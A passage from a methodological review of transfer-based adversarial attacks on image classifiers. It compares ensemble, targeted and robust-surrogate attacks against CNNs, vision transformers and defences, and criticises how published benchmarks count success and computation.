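Any accurate target is then close to any accurate surrogate, so they propose sampling the surrogate's neighbours by transforming its input. But this distance compares only average losses, so two networks with the same average are at distance zero even if they make their mistakes on different photographs and have perpendicular gradients. A small distance therefore does not indicate whether an adversarial example will transfer, and it gives no reason to prefer resizing to any other change that preserves accuracy.

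OPS, which has the best average in the survey, samples inputs widely and averages the gradients. It does not learn a distribution of perturbations. Guo's group chose the transformations and the noise widths in advance, and the attack returns one example per image.

### Four CNNs with equal and unequal weights

For ensemble attacks, Wang and colleagues used the four CNNs as surrogates and again averaged over ten steps of momentum. The gradient counts below are based on the published settings, including 16 trial steps for SVRE and SMER.

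| Attack | Gradients per image | Four transformers (%) | Five defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| SVRE | 360 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
| AdaEA | 80, plus forward passes | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| SMER | 160, plus forward passes | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| CWA | 80 | 39.7 | 46.0 |

The survey's own numbers do not support its conclusion that these four methods outperform plain averaging. SMER is 0.9 points ahead of plain averaging on the transformers and 1.7 behind on the defences, while AdaEA is 0.3 points behind on the transformers and 1.1 ahead on the defences. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of a single success rate near 50% is about 1.6 points, so none of these leads is convincing. SVRE used nine times as many gradients as plain averaging and got the same result.

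This contradicts the 11-point gains that Yang's group measured for SVRE and SMER, also with four surrogates and $\epsilon=16$. The number of trial steps may explain the difference. Chen, Yin and colleagues gave SVRE only four trial steps and also found no gain on ImageNet. If the gains come from the extra gradients at points ahead of the current image, cutting those points should remove the gains.

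CWA did much worse than plain averaging, although the scaling study used a version of it to get high targeted success rates on unseen networks. That study ran 40 steps on up to 64 surrogates, whereas CWA had ten steps and four surrogates here. It failed to fool even ResNet-50, one of its surrogates, on 13% of the images, so it had probably not finished optimising. Yang's group found that CWA did about as well as plain averaging on four surrogates, which suggests that implementation matters too.

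The survey's ensemble table has three more rows, for Ghost Networks, LGV and MBA. Its caption says that all the attacks used the four CNNs together, but this cannot be right for every row. Plain averaging fooled Inception v3, one of the four, 99.5% of the time, as expected for a surrogate. Ghost Networks fooled it only 51.6% of the time and LGV 80.6%, rates more like those for an unseen target. Both methods make many networks out of one, and *Wrappers*, part of the documentation for the Torchattacks library, also shows LGV built from a single starting model. The rows almost certainly used ResNet-50 alone. MBA's 96.5% is weaker evidence of this, but MBA also normally starts from one network.

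Ghost Networks, LGV and MBA look better when judged as attacks on one surrogate than they do in the survey, which attributes Ghost Networks' low score to a lack of diversity. Against ViT, PiT and Visformer, Ghost Networks scored 29.7% on average, while MI-FGSM on the unmodified ResNet-50 scored 21.1%. The table gives 9.9% for Ghost Networks on Swin, which is out of line with the rest of the row and may be a misprint. LGV scored 44.6% on the four transformers, though in ten steps it would have used only ten of its 40 saved networks. MBA scored 71.0% on the same transformers, well above the four-CNN ensembles, and also beat them on the defences with 56.6%.

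A single transformer can also serve as an ensemble. LL2S randomly varies the attention inside a ViT, among other changes, somewhat as Ghost Networks alter a CNN. With that ViT as its only surrogate, it fooled the other three transformers 85.8% of the time and the four CNNs almost as often, at 84.3%.

Better sampling on one network can thus beat plain averaging over four, as ANDA, PGN, MEF and OPS all did. Extra computation is not the whole explanation, because MEF used 200 gradients on one CNN and SVRE up to 360 on four. The comparison also puts ensembles at a disadvantage. The survey leaves out combinations of attacks from different categories, so its ensembles lacked random resizing and neighbourhood sampling, and Yang's group had found that resizing alone added almost 20 points to a four-network ensemble. Even so, going from ResNet-50 to all four CNNs raised MI-FGSM's success on transformers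 from 22.8% to 54.4% with only 30 more gradients, while VMI-FGSM used 200 more to gain 24 points.

### Choosing the wrong answer

Targeted attacks produced much larger differences. In this table, plain averaging uses the four CNNs as surrogates, and the other attacks use ResNet-50. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to use at each step. The Everywhere attack divides the image into small regions and perturbs them to make the surrogate detect the target class in every one.

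| Attack | Four transformers (%) | HGD (%) | Other four defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 73.7 | 86.8 | 1.5 |
| Everywhere | 49.1 | 56.3 | 0.6 |
| MBA | 40.7 | 56.8 | 0.2 |
| OPS | 23.2 | 70.0 | 42.4 |
| Plain averaging | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

L2T made networks from another family predict the chosen class, out of a thousand possible classes, in nearly three quarters of attempts. The first ensemble attacks succeeded much less often, even when the source and target networks were both CNNs. The survey's text ranks the Everywhere attack first and says that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better. But L2T, which the survey classes as untargeted, leads on all four transformers.

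Four of the five defences stopped almost all attacks. Apart from OPS, no attack in the targeted tables exceeded a 0.3% success rate on the adversarially trained network or 0.4% on randomized smoothing. L2T fooled the fifth defence, HGD, more often than it fooled the average transformer. A filter trained to remove certain perturbations evidently offers little protection against newer ones.

The OPS results break this pattern so sharply that they are suspect. Its reported targeted success rate was 45.2% on the adversarially trained network but only 19.7% on an undefended VGG-16. Its scores on the five defences were 45.2%, 70.0%, 36.3%, 48.8% and 39.1%. AITL, another attack that transforms the image, scored 45.8%, 77.2%, 36.9%, 67.6% and 40.4% on the same defences in the *untargeted* test. The most likely explanation is that any wrong answer was counted as a success when OPS was tested on the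 defences.

The ensemble results are better evidence about optimisation than about transfer. SVRE reached the target class on only 9% of images on two of its own surrogates, and AdaEA on only 0.5% on its surrogate VGG-16, so neither attack succeeded even against all the models it was optimised on. Plain averaging reached the target on at least 98.9% of images on three of its four surrogates, but almost never transferred to a transformer. Four CNNs without input sampling are a poor basis for targeted attacks on other architecture families, at least at these settings.

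### Surrogates trained to be robust

An attacker can also improve the surrogate. DRA fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients more closely match those of the true distribution of images in each class. In the untargeted tests by Wang and colleagues, DRA averaged 82.0% on the transformers, about the same as MEF, and 82.3% on the defences, about the same as OPS. It scored highest of all the attacks on the adversarially trained network (70.8%, against 60.9% for OPS) and on randomized smoothing (85.7%, against 69.4%).

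Adversarial training has a similar side effect. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of the same designs. The surrogates were small versions of three CNNs and a vision transformer, and the targets were eight larger designs, also in both versions. The attack, run on 2,000 images with $\epsilon=16$, was MIG, a form of MI-FGSM that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the current one. The table gives the targets' remaining accuracy, so a lower number means better transfer.

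| Surrogate's training | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets (%) | Accuracy of standard targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Standard | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Robust surrogates produced stronger attacks against both kinds of target. Each column compares attacks on the same networks, so errors on clean inputs cannot explain the difference within a column, though they may explain part of the difference between columns. Awad and colleagues conclude from the lowest figure in the table, 13.2%, that robust networks are surprisingly fragile when attacked with examples made on other robust networks. But adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so these targets may have been less accurate than the others even before the attack.

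The gain was 35 points against robust targets but only 6 against standard ones. This agrees with the early success of ensembles that included defended networks. Testing the robust networks only with standard surrogates would overstate their robustness, because they kept 48% accuracy against those attacks but only 13% with a different choice of surrogate. The pattern held from CNNs to transformers and from transformers to CNNs, so a robust surrogate can be useful even when it belongs to a different family from the target.

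### An ensemble result from medical images

Results from medical imaging seem to independently support ensembles. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on four collections of medical images, using four CNNs and three transformers. Against targets other than the named surrogate, the ensemble attack succeeded 92.3% of the time, while the other six each succeeded between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time.

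This is weak evidence because the ensemble attack probably had access to the weights of the networks it was tested on. It combined the gradients of all the surrogates in one family, and the targets came from that same family. The networks also used their ImageNet weights with no training on medical images, so they could not be expected to identify skin lesions correctly even without an attack. Three of the collections have five, seven or nine classes, and a classifier that guessed uniformly would be wrong 80% to 89% of the time.

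The other results look much like the effect of a high error rate on unaltered images. Raising the perturbation budget from 2 to 32 increased success on unseen CNNs only from 75.5% to 79.0% at most, and one-step FGSM transferred as well as VMI-FGSM, which almost no other study has found. Curl and colleagues interpret the flat curve as a sign that success is largely independent of perturbation size, but they gave no error rate for unaltered images. If the networks already misclassified most of those images, success would hardly depend on the perturbation.

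### What a fair test needs

Most of these problems have simple remedies, starting with the clean error rate. The survey counts every misclassification as a success, including those of images the network would have misclassified unaltered. This can matter a lot for its adversarially trained target. ADA, an attack that trains a network to generate perturbations, scored 38.4% on that target, so the clean error rate is at most 38.4% unless ADA's perturbations corrected some mistakes. If the clean error rate is 38.4%, ANDA's score of 43.1% means that it fooled the target network on about 8% of the images the network had classified correctly. The same calculation gives 15% for MEF (which scored 47.6%), 37% for OPS (60.9%) and 53% for DRA (70.8%). The highest of these four rates is nearly seven times the lowest, while the reported scores differ by less than a factor of two. Adding a row for unaltered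 images to each table would make this calculation exact.

Liu and colleagues measure computation by the number of transformed copies per step, which is enough to compare attacks that use one network and the same number of steps. Comparisons that include fine-tuned surrogates must also count the gradients used in fine-tuning. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so ten epochs of fine-tuning take about 12.8 million gradients. Spread over 1,000 test photographs, that is 12,800 per photograph, more than OPS takes even with $a=b=30$. Spread over a million photographs, it is about 13. Whether MBA or LGV takes less computation than OPS therefore depends on how many examples the user intends to make, so a paper should report the computation for training and for attacking separately.

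The unseen networks should also remain unseen while researchers design the attack. The survey's adversarial examples were made using only its CNNs, but the attacks' inventors often had access to its transformers. Guo and colleagues evaluated OPS with an earlier version of the same benchmark code, on ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, and plotted its success on ViT at different settings. OPS's score of 94.8% may partly reflect choices that suit these four networks. The four also differ in how closely they resemble a CNN. Visformer keeps convolutions in its early layers, and most attacks fooled it much more often than ViT. Plain averaging over four CNNs, for example, scored 67.5% on Visformer and 32.2% on ViT. A stricter test would fix every setting first and then use a family of networks that nobody had tried during development.

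Wang and colleagues advise saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because many papers test images with fractional pixel values that such files cannot store. Rounding to whole values changes each pixel by at most half a level, which is negligible with a budget of 16 but a quarter of the budget when $\epsilon=2$, as in some of the scaling study's tests. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, which could weaken an attack that relies on such detail much more than rounding does.

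The choice of surrogate can matter more than any of this. ANDA's average lead over VMI-FGSM on four transformers was 13 points when Fang's group used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but less than 1 point with VGG-19. The survey tested ANDA only from ResNet-50, where it looks best. Two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may also be attacking different networks, because the PyTorch library has replaced its standard ResNet weights with versions trained on more heavily augmented images. Wang and colleagues describe the new versions as more robust. A fair comparison would repeat each attack from surrogates of several designs, with several separately trained copies of each, and report the spread. Testing on more photographs reduces only the error from the choice of photographs, so it would not remove the 12-point difference between ANDA's two leads.
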